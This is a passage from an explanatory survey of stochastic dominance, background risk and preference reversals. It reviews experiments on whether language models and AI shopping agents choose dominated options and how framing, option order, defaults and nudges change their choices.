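This assumes that her prices hold for both buying and selling. If £12 is only the least she would accept for B, and she would pay at most £7 for it, the dealer has to sell B for £7 and buy A for £8, and loses £1. The dealer profits only if the most she would pay for B is more than the least she would accept for A. The dealer also needs her to keep the same preferences throughout and consider each trade on its own. If she expects the third trade, she can refuse the first. A preference reversal is therefore evidence of inconsistency, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone could take her money.

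### Background risk

People also face risks that none of their choices can remove. Tarsney gives the example of a young woman choosing a fund for her retirement savings. She cares about her total wealth when she retires, which also depends on her other assets. The uncertainty about those assets is a *background risk*. It can make one choice stochastically dominate another when neither would otherwise, even though it is the same whichever fund she picks.

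Tarsney's main example is a choice between doing nothing and taking a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death. Neither option dominates, because the gamble has a better chance of saving two lives and doing nothing has a better chance of avoiding a death. Suppose that only the total number of lives saved matters, and that other events will save some number from 1 to 100, all equally likely. Without the gamble, the chance of a total of at least 50 is 51%. With it, the chance is 53% if the gamble succeeds and 50% if it fails, or 51.5% overall. The gamble helps because success raises the total to at least 50 if other events save 48 or 49 lives, while failure lowers it below 50 only if they save exactly 50.

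The gamble still doesn't dominate, because it does worse at the very bottom of the range of totals. Doing nothing guarantees a total of at least 1, while the gamble gives only a 99.5% chance of that. This exception disappears only if the background has no lowest level and its probabilities fall slowly enough towards the bottom. For this gamble, each total must be less than about 1.62 times as likely as the total just below it.

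A bell curve of any width eventually breaks this condition because its tail falls ever more steeply. With a standard deviation of 100 lives, the failure begins about 4,800 lives below the average, or 48 standard deviations. This prevents the gamble from dominating, even though the chance of a background total that low is less than 1 in 10^500.

In *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2020), Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz prove the general result that if X has a higher average than Y, some random noise Z, independent of both, makes X + Z first-order dominate Y + Z. A single source of noise can do this for any finite list of gambles with finite moments, so everyone who obeys dominance must then rank them by their averages. The noise has to be unbounded unless the gambles meet special conditions, and its tails generally have to be thicker than a bell curve's. It can still be very close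 to a bell curve, with a small probability of an additional disturbance.

The noise needn't be enormous. For one small gamble with a positive average payoff, Pomatto and colleagues construct noise with a standard deviation of $3,525 that makes accepting the gamble dominate refusing it. They compare this noise to the risk of losing a job or of a change in house prices. The comparison shows that the amount of noise is realistic, but not that anyone's actual risks have tails of the right shape.

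### Dominance as a complete theory of choice

Tarsney, who discovered the effect independently, builds on it a theory of rational choice in which an option is permissible if and only if no other available option dominates it. This rule normally permits almost any attitude to risk, but with enough background uncertainty it comes close to requiring people to maximise expected value.

To show how close, Tarsney changes the gamble so that it causes one death with probability 0.5, saves two lives with probability p, and otherwise does nothing. On average, it does better than doing nothing if p is above 0.25. He models the background with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, and sets a 95% chance that the total is within 500 lives of the average. The gamble then dominates doing nothing if p is above about 0.25226.

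The result is very different for tiny chances of enormous benefits. If the prize is g lives, the gamble dominates when

p > 0.5 × (e^(1/167) − 1) / (1 − e^(−g/167))

where 167 describes the width of this background. For a prize of 2,000 lives, expected value favours the gamble once p is above 0.00025, but dominance requires about 0.0030, twelve times as much. A larger prize hardly lowers this figure, because the denominator is already almost 1. Tarsney sees this as an advantage over expected value, which lets a sufficiently large prize outweigh any improbability. More generally, a long shot can dominate saving one life for certain only if its chance of success is above a minimum, which is roughly one divided by the width of the range that contains the middle half of the background distribution. If that range is a billion lives wide, the minimum is about one in a billion.

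Tarsney argues that anyone who cares about the total good in the world has this kind of uncertainty. Nobody knows how many beings the universe contains or how well their lives go, and a reasonable prior for the size of the universe has very thick tails. He adds that giving even a small probability to a thick-tailed distribution makes a person's overall distribution thick-tailed, because far from the centre the thickest tail outweighs the others.

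It seems strange that a decision about lives on Earth would depend on uncertainty about distant galaxies. Tarsney replies with the story of Methuselah, the only being in his universe, who can take 100 years of happy life for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Then he learns that a box will later add or subtract a random number of years, typically thousands. Whatever total he hopes to reach, including 100 years, the gamble now gives him a better chance of reaching it, so his reason for choosing the certain 100 years is gone. This is convincing for Methuselah, who will live through the total himself, but less so for someone who doesn't think the results of her choice add up to a single total with good and bad events in remote places.

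The argument also works only if the background is independent of the gamble. That can fail if, for example, someone is unsure how much a certain kind of life is worth, and such lives are at stake both in her choice and elsewhere. An infinite universe is another difficulty. Tarsney says he has little to offer on it, except that it is at least as much of a problem for expected value. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to replace expected value entirely with dominance, but finds dominance useful as a backup where expected values fail.

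Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024) prove in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* that, under plausible levels of background risk, no theory can describe people who are risk-averse about small gambles, obey dominance and take their background risk into account. Someone who turns down a small favourable bet must therefore be ignoring her other risks or choosing a dominated total. The result covers expected utility, prospect theory and rank-dependent utility.

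### Which choices and risks belong together

By combining the results of separate choices, an evaluator can find mistakes that no single choice reveals, but the evaluator must first justify combining them. This is easy to justify for Tversky and Kahneman's pair of decisions, because one person receives the sum of the results and sees both decisions before making either. If any of these details changes, the same choices may no longer be a mistake.

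Suppose an AI system makes the first decision for one client, taking the sure $240, and the second for another client, taking the risky loss. Neither client receives the total, so neither has a dominated result. An evaluator who adds the two results assumes that one client's gain can make up for the other's loss.

The woman who took £46 made a mistake if she knew that the second decision was coming. If it came as a surprise, she already had the £46 and could add either £1,048 or an even chance of £1,000 or £1,100. Neither option dominates the other, so neither of her choices was a mistake. An evaluator who scores an agent over many choices therefore needs to know what the agent could foresee at each one. Rabin and Weizsäcker also mention a theory in which people care about good and bad news as it arrives, so treating risks separately can be rational if they are resolved at different times.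 This reasoning doesn't apply to choosing A and D, because those results arrive together.

Grouping more choices together doesn't always produce dominance. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that when people consider a larger series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to maximise expected value throughout. For example, a coin toss might offer an even chance of winning £200 or losing £100. Over 100 independent tosses, the chance of an overall loss is only about 0.04%, so most people would accept the series even if they would refuse a single toss. But refusing the series doesn't violate dominance, because accepting it still carries a small chance of a loss that refusing avoids.

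If the evaluator adds thick-tailed background risk, refusing even a single toss could violate dominance. The evaluator would then have to defend a particular distribution for everything else that might happen to the chooser, including events too rare to have been measured. A cautious person who rejected that distribution, or who didn't think her other risks belonged in the same total, could reasonably reject the verdict.

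## Do language models choose dominated options?

When one of two simple gambles is plainly better, language models nearly always seem to choose it. AI shopping agents have done worse, sometimes paying more for a product when an identical one was cheaper. Nobody seems to have published a test of language models on opaque pairs such as G+ and G−, so we don't know whether they make the same mistake most people make on those pairs.

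### Twelve models and two portfolios

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (July 2026) reported the broadest test so far that resembles a dominance test. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, giving only each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation. Each model had to answer with a single *token* (the unit of text that a language model produces at each step), either A or B, so it could not work anything out in writing. The twelve included GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and seven models whose weights anyone can download.

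In some pairs, one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower standard deviation. Buchanan and Foster call preferring that portfolio *monotonicity*, and all twelve models scored the maximum of 1.000 on this measure.

A pair counts as a success if the model gives the better portfolio a higher probability than the worse one, so a model that would choose the better portfolio 51% of the time gets the same score as one that would choose it 99% of the time. Many models also favour whichever option comes first. To correct for this, Buchanan and Foster showed each pair twice, with the labels swapped, and removed the part of the preference that stayed with the label.

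This scoring can count a pair as a success even when the model often picks the worse portfolio. Suppose a model's odds of choosing A are 20 to 1 when A is the better portfolio and 3 to 1 when A is the worse one, so it is biased towards the label A in both cases. After the correction, its odds in favour of the better portfolio are √(20/3), or about 2.6 to 1, and the pair counts as a success. But the model picks the worse portfolio 75% of the time when that portfolio is labelled A, and about 40% of the time across both versions.

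The real models probably did much better than this, since Buchanan and Foster found that position mattered mainly when the portfolios were identical or nearly so. But a monotonicity score of 1.000 does not mean the violation rate was zero.

### What the portfolio pairs tested

Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models "uniformly respect stochastic dominance". But their pairs tested mean-risk dominance, under which a portfolio with a lower average return and a wider spread is dominated even though it can have the better chance of a very high return.

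None of the pairs can have been a sure case of first-order dominance. If returns follow bell curves, one portfolio can first-order dominate another only when their standard deviations are equal. The design excludes such pairs because it requires the better portfolio to have a lower *second moment*, which is the square of the standard deviation plus the square of the expected return. If the standard deviations were equal, the portfolio with the higher expected return would have the higher second moment.

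The pairs come closer to testing second-order dominance, because every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser prefers the better portfolio if returns follow bell curves. Buchanan and Foster note that a risk-seeker might not. They estimate that all twelve models are risk-averse by default, although they were able to change one model's attitude to risk by fine-tuning it. A model could have scored 1.000 by always picking the portfolio with the lower standard deviation. The result is good evidence that models don't choose a portfolio that is worse on both of the numbers they are shown, but it is little evidence about whether they can compare two full lists of prizes and probabilities.

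Dominated options did affect how the models chose between the other options. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio to a pair, worse than both on return and on risk, and measured how far this changed the odds between the original two. Their index is 1 if the odds stay the same and approaches 0 as the change grows. The averages ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 (31B) to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B).

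In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15, enough to turn an even choice into 94% against 6%. A score of 0.920 means a factor of about 1.17, which turns an even choice into 54% against 46%. Neither change violates dominance, because the model may never choose the third portfolio. Buchanan and Foster found that the third portfolio mostly changed how strongly a model preferred one of the other two, so it would change the model's choice only when those two were nearly tied. An evaluator who adds a dominated option as a trap could still change the choice between the remaining options.

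### Gambles that models choose but price lower

Another experiment in 2026 used gambles with stated prizes and probabilities, and included newer models that could reason before answering. The experimenter sent 25,920 prompts, each in a new session, to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The experiment mainly looked for preference reversals, so 28 of the 36 pairs of gambles set a likely small prize against an unlikely large one. In the other eight pairs, one gamble dominated the other.

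For each pair, the model had to choose the gamble it preferred in some prompts and give the lowest price at which it would sell one of them in others. The eight dominance pairs, tested with three prompt formats, two levels of reasoning and ten repetitions, produced 1,920 direct choices and twice as many prices.

The experimenter measured the chance that a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices would rank the gambles differently. If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices the riskier one higher 65% of the time, with ties split evenly, this chance is 0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.59, or 59%. On the 28 ordinary pairs, in the main format, this chance averaged 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest.

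Most of the disagreement between the models' choices and prices went in one direction. Models chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one in 38.9% of cases at the lowest settings and 25.4% at the highest. Random answers would also produce some disagreement, but not this much in one direction. Even if choices were matched to prices as favourably as possible, disagreement would still be 34.2% at the lowest settings and 27.1% at the highest.

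On the eight dominance pairs, disagreement between the models' choices and prices was low. This suggests that the models could compare gambles when there was no trade-off, and that their reversals came from the conflict between a better chance and a bigger prize. But this is only indirect evidence about dominance violations, because a model that always chose the dominated gamble and priced it higher would also have zero disagreement. Such consistent mistakes are unlikely on simple pairs, so the models probably ranked them correctly, but the share of dominated choices would be a better measure.

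In the experimenter's opening example, a business must decide which of two sales leads to call first. One has an 80% chance of a $300 job, and the other has a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. The experimenter describes their expected values as equal, but they are $240 and $280. This error doesn't affect the results, because the experimenter deliberately included some test pairs with unequal expected values. Neither lead dominates, so a model that recommends the first has made no clear mistake, though it gives up $40 on average for a better chance of getting some work.

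The reversals also do not show that a dealer could drain money from these models with the three trades described earlier, because the experimenter asked only for selling prices. A model that could see its earlier answers might have given different ones.

### Pairs that take a little more thought

A dominated option can be easy to identify without being obvious at a glance. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that one Tenit was worth exactly one Tana. The models then chose between a lottery and a sure 10, 8 or 5 units of one of the currencies. The lottery paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances, so it was certain to be worth 10. For anyone who cares only about the money's value, taking the 8 or the 5 is a statewise dominated choice.

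Before choosing, the models read that people tended to favour one of the currencies, for example by preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. At all three amounts, the models took the sure option more often when it was in the favoured currency. The effect shrank as the loss grew, most clearly when the sure amount was only 5, but it did not disappear. The models therefore responded to the loss but still made at least some dominated choices.

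Yechiam and Tarabeih ran a second version to test whether the models favoured Tenits because people might have an unstated reason for preferring them. It used statements such as "people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas", which give no reason to favour Tenits, since people would choose 12 over 11 even if the two currencies were worth the same. The models still tended to favour the currency that people had supposedly chosen. Both models are from 2024, so the result may not hold for current ones.

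The Cambridge Gambling Task, a standard test of decisions under risk, also contains dominated choices. A coin is in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and the player bets on the colour of the box that holds it. For any given stake, betting on the rarer colour is first-order dominated, because the possible win and loss are the same but the chance of winning is lower. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that people did not consistently bet on the more common colour, particularly when the split was close, such as six to four. Claude, DeepSeek and two GPT models matched or beat people's total scores. Those totals also depend on how much each player staked, so they don't directly measure how often players chose dominated bets.

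### Shopping agents

An agent has to find the relevant facts before it can compare options, so it can go wrong in more ways. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and asked AI agents to buy one of eight products shown in a screenshot. In the tests below, the eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher customer rating. The instructions asked only for a product that would suit a typical person and didn't mention price or rating.

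The table gives the share of purchases in which the agent failed to pick the better listing. An agent choosing at random would fail 87.5% of the time.

| Model | One listing 1% cheaper | One listing 10% cheaper | One listing rated 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
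| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models usually did better. Claude Sonnet 4.0 almost never missed a cheaper listing, but it missed the higher rating about four times as often as its predecessor. It also did worse when all eight prices differed. With random differences of around 30 cents, it failed to buy the cheapest product 8.3% of the time, compared with 12.6% for GPT-4.1.

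The agents' explanations suggest several causes. Some agents treated all the listings as identical, apparently because they missed the difference. Others noticed the better listing but chose another without giving a reason. A third group explained the difference away, for instance by calling the lower price a display error or saying they preferred the standard price.

These explanations affect how we should count the failures. An agent that overlooks a lower price has misread the page, but its preferences may be sensible. An agent that really believes the price is an error isn't choosing between the options as the evaluator described them. But the customer overpays in every case, so the overall failure rate is still the right figure for someone deciding whether to trust the agent with a credit card. These purchases involved no stated probabilities, so they don't show how well an agent would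 compare risky options.

### What tests of averages and consistency imply

Many more experiments have examined whether models choose consistently or follow expected value. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested four axioms of expected utility theory, including transitivity and independence, and found that models complied more often when they reasoned before answering. A chooser who satisfied all four axioms for every lottery, and always wanted more money, would never choose a dominated option. But the models did not always comply, and the paper did not test dominance itself.

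They also offered a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, a series of choices between a sure amount and a chance of a larger prize. It switched sharply from one to the other at about the point where the gamble's average payout equalled the sure amount. This is more informative about dominance, because a dominating lottery always has the higher average, so a chooser who reliably takes the higher average never chooses a dominated lottery. The inference is less secure when the averages are close, as with G+ and G−, since a model that chooses reliably when the gap is £5 may not do so when it is 40 pence.

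*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, October 2026) reports similar figures for nine models choosing between a sure option and a 50/50 gamble, with stakes of up to £12. Five of them, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher average payoff and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it 83.5% of the time in the first case and 10.8% in the second. Llama 4 Maverick took it 31.9% and 22.8% of the time, so its choices depended little on average payoffs.

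Choosing the option with the lower average violates dominance only if the other option dominates it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's figures, for example, could partly reflect caution. The figures show which models we can expect to avoid dominated options simply because they follow averages. GPT-4o mini isn't one of them, since it took the gamble 53.6% of the time when the gamble had the lower average, despite its perfect monotonicity score in Buchanan and Foster's test. It apparently chooses well when one option is better on both of the numbers shown, but less well when it has to weigh prizes against probabilities.

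Consistency is even weaker evidence that a model avoids dominated options. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, had GPT-3.5 divide 100 points between two risky assets at 25 different sets of prices, and repeated this 100 times. In 95 of the 100 runs, a single utility function could explain all 25 decisions, although consistency fell when the prices were worded differently. But a consistent chooser can still violate dominance. Suppose two assets pay out in different but equally likely events, and someone always spends everything on the first. Their choices fit a utility function that values only the first asset. Yet whenever the first asset costs more, they could get a larger payout with the same probability by spending everything on the second.

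Some people choose consistently and still pick dominated options. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) examines three datasets from tasks like this one. Among people who were fully consistent, between 22% and 36% of choices on average violated first-order dominance, about the same as among everyone else. So we can't infer from GPT-3.5's high score how many dominated purchases it made. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reviews many other consistency tests of models, and the same caution applies to them.

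### The opaque pairs

No published study seems to have given language models Birnbaum's merged lotteries, or any other pair that hides dominance equally well. This is a large gap, because people choose the dominated option about 70% of the time on these pairs, compared with a few per cent of the time on simple pairs. If researchers had tested people only on simple pairs, they would have concluded that people almost never choose dominated options.

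Broader studies of human biases in models don't fill the gap. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put sixteen classic questions to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024, but none of the questions concerns dominance. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, such as whether to take a sure gain, but more rational answers to questions about beliefs, such as how to interpret a small sample. The choice between G+ and G− resembles both kinds of question. It asks for a preference, but it has a right answer, and most people who chose G− also believed that it was more likely to pay better. We could therefore use these results to predict that larger and more advanced models would choose either more like people or more rationally.

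Reasoning models will probably choose G+, because the calculations are short. It takes six multiplications to find the averages, £87.70 and £87.30, and a few more lines to compare the chances of reaching each prize. It would be surprising if a current model did these sums and then chose G−. A model that must answer with one letter can't write out the sums, so it may choose the lottery with two large prizes, as people tend to.

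However, being able to do the calculations may not be enough. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* describes an investment experiment with eight GPT models, the latest being GPT-5.4. The models' probability estimates were close to correct, but cues unrelated to the payoffs still changed their recommendations. Similarly, a model might know how to compare G+ and G− but do so only when something in the prompt leads it to.

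There also seems to be no dominance test of any model released since mid-2026. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) includes newer models, such as GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it has them play matching pennies, a guessing game in which neither move dominates the other. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes on simple pairs, though older models already made few. The merged lotteries would be a harder test, and would take little compute because each choice is only a few lines of text.

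## How far do wording and presentation change language models' choices?

Many language models change their choice when an experimenter describes the same options in different words, lists them in another order or marks one as the default. The effect is largest in models that answer immediately and usually much smaller in models that reason first, at least when one option has a better average outcome. Such a change doesn't by itself violate dominance, but it can lead to a dominated choice.

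### From a framing effect to a dominated choice

Suppose a model values a ticket with a 90% chance of £100 at £85 when the description gives the chance of winning, but at £75 when it gives the 10% chance of winning nothing. Suppose it also values a second ticket, with a 90% chance of £95, at £81 when the description gives the chance of winning. If the first ticket is described by its chance of winning nothing and the second by its chance of winning, the model chooses the second, because it values that ticket at £81 and the first at £75. But the first ticket dominates the second, since it has the same chance of winning and pays £5 more.

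The same thing happens whenever rewording a lottery changes the value the model assigns to it more than making the lottery worse does. This assumes that the model values each option from its own description alone. A model that sees both options together might translate them into the same form and notice that one is better.

A framing effect can also produce a dominated result even when both options are worded the same way. Bini and colleagues illustrate framing with two questions that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. In the first, the chooser has just received $1,000 and can take another $500 for certain or an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, she has received $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both questions: $1,500 for certain, or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people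 take the sure amount in the first question and the gamble in the second.

Now let a coin toss decide which question she faces, and make each of her favoured options $10 worse:

| Coin | Her choice | Her final amount | Final amount with the opposite choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads: she receives $1,000 | gain $490 | $1,490 | $1,000 or $2,000 |
| Tails: she receives $2,000 | lose $10 or $1,010 | $990 or $1,990 | $1,500 |

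If she still makes the same choices, she has a 25% chance of $990, a 50% chance of $1,490 and a 25% chance of $1,990. The opposite choices would have given her the same chances of amounts $10 higher.

This works only if her preferences are strong enough to outweigh the $10. Someone who finds the options almost equal may also take the sure amount in one question and the gamble in the other, but switch as soon as either costs her $1. The same construction could then cost her less than $1. Someone who is exactly indifferent makes no mistake by choosing based on the wording. A flip between two nearly equal options is therefore weaker evidence than a flip that persists after the experimenter makes the favoured option worse. Most framing experiments on models use options with equal or similar averages and don't then make the favoured option worse.

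### Lives saved and lives lost

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested how wording affects models' choices in four scenarios, including a disease outbreak and a wildfire. Each scenario put 600 units at risk, such as people or thousands of dollars. The safe option saved a third of them for certain, and the gamble saved all or none. Each scenario had a gain wording ("200 people are saved for certain") and a loss wording ("400 people will die for certain"). The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

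Before choosing, a model could sometimes read a few of seven cards about the options, on topics such as costs, timing and reliability. The table shows the share of safe choices without cards, and the gap between the two wordings both without cards and when the model could read up to four.

| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap in points, no cards | Gap in points, up to four cards |
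|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |

Reading more seems to have helped most of the models, but most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble. The models already chose the safe option almost every time in the gain wording, so anything that made it more attractive would mainly add safe choices in the loss wording and narrow the gap.

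The gaps without cards are very large. But in the two scenarios that state an exact chance of success, both options save 200 lives on average, and Chandramouli and Gernand didn't test worse versions of either. So we can't tell how many lives GPT-4.1 would give up to keep choosing the safe option in one wording and the gamble in the other.

The two wordings may also mean different things to a reader. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) cites experiments by David Mandel in which the effect largely disappears once researchers account for how people interpret the numbers. If "200 people are saved" means at least 200, the safe option is better than the exact number suggests, and if "400 people will die" means at least 400, it is worse. A model that interprets the sentences this way has reason to change its choice.

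Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios to 198 students. When students had opened at most one card before deciding, they made safe choices 19 percentage points more often with the gain wording. This isn't a clean comparison with the models, because the students saw each topic in only one wording and always answered the gain questions first.

Rewording a request for advice more often changes a model's confidence than reverses its answer. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared seven models' recommendations on high-stakes questions that stated the same probability as a gain or as a loss. The recommendation changed category in 32.4% of matched sets. In 98.1% of those cases, one of the two answers was "uncertain", so models switched directly between yes and no in only about 0.6% of all sets.

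### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, varied more features of the presentation at once. They gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of gambles:

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 |
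| 3 | 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

Neither option dominates in any pair. The prompts presented each pair as possible wins and as possible losses, with the options in both orders. Some prompts stated the probabilities, and others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. Prompts asked for either no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical one. This made 324 questions, and each model answered each one ten times.

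The models fell into two groups. The choices of the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a chooser who always takes the option with the higher average. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models, which included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.14 for people. The order of the options, their framing as gains or losses, and the requested explanation had little effect on the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones.

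The order result is the most worrying for dominance, because no sensible preference depends on which option comes first. If a conversational model favours the first option strongly enough, it will choose it even when it is slightly worse.

The frame result needs careful interpretation because the two frames present different gambles rather than the same gamble in different words. Winning $3,500 and losing $3,500 are different outcomes. Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if it takes an option when the payoffs are wins and avoids it when they are losses. That suits a chooser who goes by average payoffs. A cautious chooser might take the certain $3,500 in the second pair, and also accept a certain loss of $3,500 to avoid an 80% chance of losing $5,000. A single utility function can explain both choices, yet she would score 0 for consistency on this pair. Someone who tossed a coin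 every time would get a perfect score, because their expected choice rate would be 50% in both frames. This may partly explain why people, who were less decisive as a group, appeared less sensitive to the frame than conversational models.

When shown lists of past payoffs, every leading model chose the higher-average option less often. The shift was moderate for the reasoning models and very large for the conversational ones. Most of the smaller open reasoning models also shifted a lot, so reasoning gave less protection here than it did against changes of order. People, by contrast, followed averages more closely when they saw such lists.

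A model that chooses differently when shown a history of payoffs instead of the probabilities isn't always making a mistake, because a random history can differ from the probabilities that produced it. In the first pair, the option with the lower true average has the higher average in nearly half of all 20-payoff histories. Someone who sees only such a history has a good reason to choose that option.

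Most models followed averages more closely when they had to add a one-sentence explanation than when they gave only a letter, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of the gain. The prompts asked for a choice "plus" an explanation, so some models may have chosen first and explained afterwards. Ge and colleagues did not test whether the order matters.

### Mathematical training or time to think?

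To find out why the two groups differ, Ge and colleagues compared open models that come in both a conversational and a reasoning version. For each version they estimated a decisiveness parameter, which is close to zero when a model chooses almost at random and can't exceed 1,000. The table gives the estimates for losses with stated probabilities.

| Model family | Conversational version | Reasoning version |
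|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | 403 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 121 | 1,000 |

In each family, the reasoning version also followed averages much more closely. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the groups. They also examined Olmo models after each stage of training. The later stages, which use preference comparisons and rewards for correct answers, made no systematic difference, so the researchers suspect that the first stage, in which the model learns from example answers, accounts for the gap between the two versions.

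However, Olmo's conversational version started from the reasoning version as it stood after that first stage. It had therefore already been trained on the reasoning examples, and further training on conversation apparently weakened their effect. The comparison also can't separate what a model learned in training from the benefit of writing out a calculation before answering, since reasoning models have both advantages.

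Varying how long the same model reasons is a better way to separate the effects of reasoning and training. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, varied this for GPT-5, among other models. At the lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 accepted a basket labelled as the default 99% of the time. At a medium setting, it did so less often than people, who accepted it 88% of the time. The amount of reasoning therefore changes how a model responds to presentation, even when its training stays the same.

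### When the story changes

Payne gave five models choices with the same payoffs in different stories. In each, the model could take half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point or a 25% chance of two points. All three options average half a point. One version of each story presented the points as gains, and the other as a way to prevent further losses. The table shows the share of decisions in which models chose the certain half point.

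| Story | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Change of career | 41.6% | 87.2% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% |

Losses led the models to take more risks in the game and the two military crises, but fewer in career decisions. The type of story also limited how much risk they took. When losing the championship game, they took the riskiest option 85.6% of the time, but in the English-language international crises they chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions. When Payne presented the border dispute in French, they escalated in 6.4% of loss decisions and 3.3% of gain decisions.

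The change of choice in the championship problem, by far the largest, is probably reasonable because the two versions describe different situations. In the gain version, the game is tied with two minutes left. If any lead wins the game, the safe option gives a 100% chance of winning, against 50% and 25% for the others, so it dominates both. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, and the most any option can do is stop the opponent from scoring another two points. A coach who cares only about winning therefore has no reason to prefer one option over another.

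The other stories' effects are harder to explain away, and Payne found that reasoning models were no less affected than the rest. The apparent conflict with Ge and colleagues' results may arise because Payne's options have equal averages, so calculating them doesn't settle the choice. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 calculated the averages in about 85% of its military decisions. In one pair of examples, it found a three-way tie both times, but chose the middle option in one and the safe option in the other. In Ge and colleagues' pairs, one option always has the higher average, if only by 10 or 36 cents, and the reasoning models usually chose it.

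If this explanation is right, a model that calculates averages and uses them to break near-ties should reject dominated options, however dramatic the story. Models that skip the calculation, as GPT-4o usually did in Payne's experiment, are at greater risk of choosing a dominated option.

Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the choices in mathematical notation. Both models were indifferent between the options every time, for both gains and losses. Payne concludes that the bias lies in the language of the stories. But in the working that Payne quotes, o3 starts from a linear value function, under which only averages matter and indifference is the only correct answer. This version therefore removed both the story and the models' freedom to be cautious.

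### Defaults and suggestions

Cherep and colleagues tested 14 models on a game with hidden prizes. An agent sees a table of baskets and can spend points to uncover how many of each prize a basket holds. It then picks a basket and earns the value of the contents minus the points it spent.

In some rounds the game labelled one basket as the default. People chose this basket 51% of the time without the label and 88% of the time with it. Most models chose it about as often as people did when it had no label, but GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini always chose it when it was labelled. Accepting the default could be reasonable, because it was the basket with the most prizes and accepting it saved the points that looking would have used up. With a default available, nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179 points, and people earned 175.

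Random suggestions are a better test because there is no general reason to accept them. People took the suggested basket 35% of the time when the suggestion came at the start, and 25% when it came after they had chosen. Many models took late suggestions between 42% and 77% of the time. Others rejected them too often, and o3-mini accepted only 7%. Most models earned less than people in these rounds, but o3, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched them.

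*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that models sometimes gave up the basket they had chosen for a worse one that was suggested to them. This comes close to a dominance violation, but much of each basket could still be hidden at that point, so a model that switched may not have knowingly chosen a dominated option.

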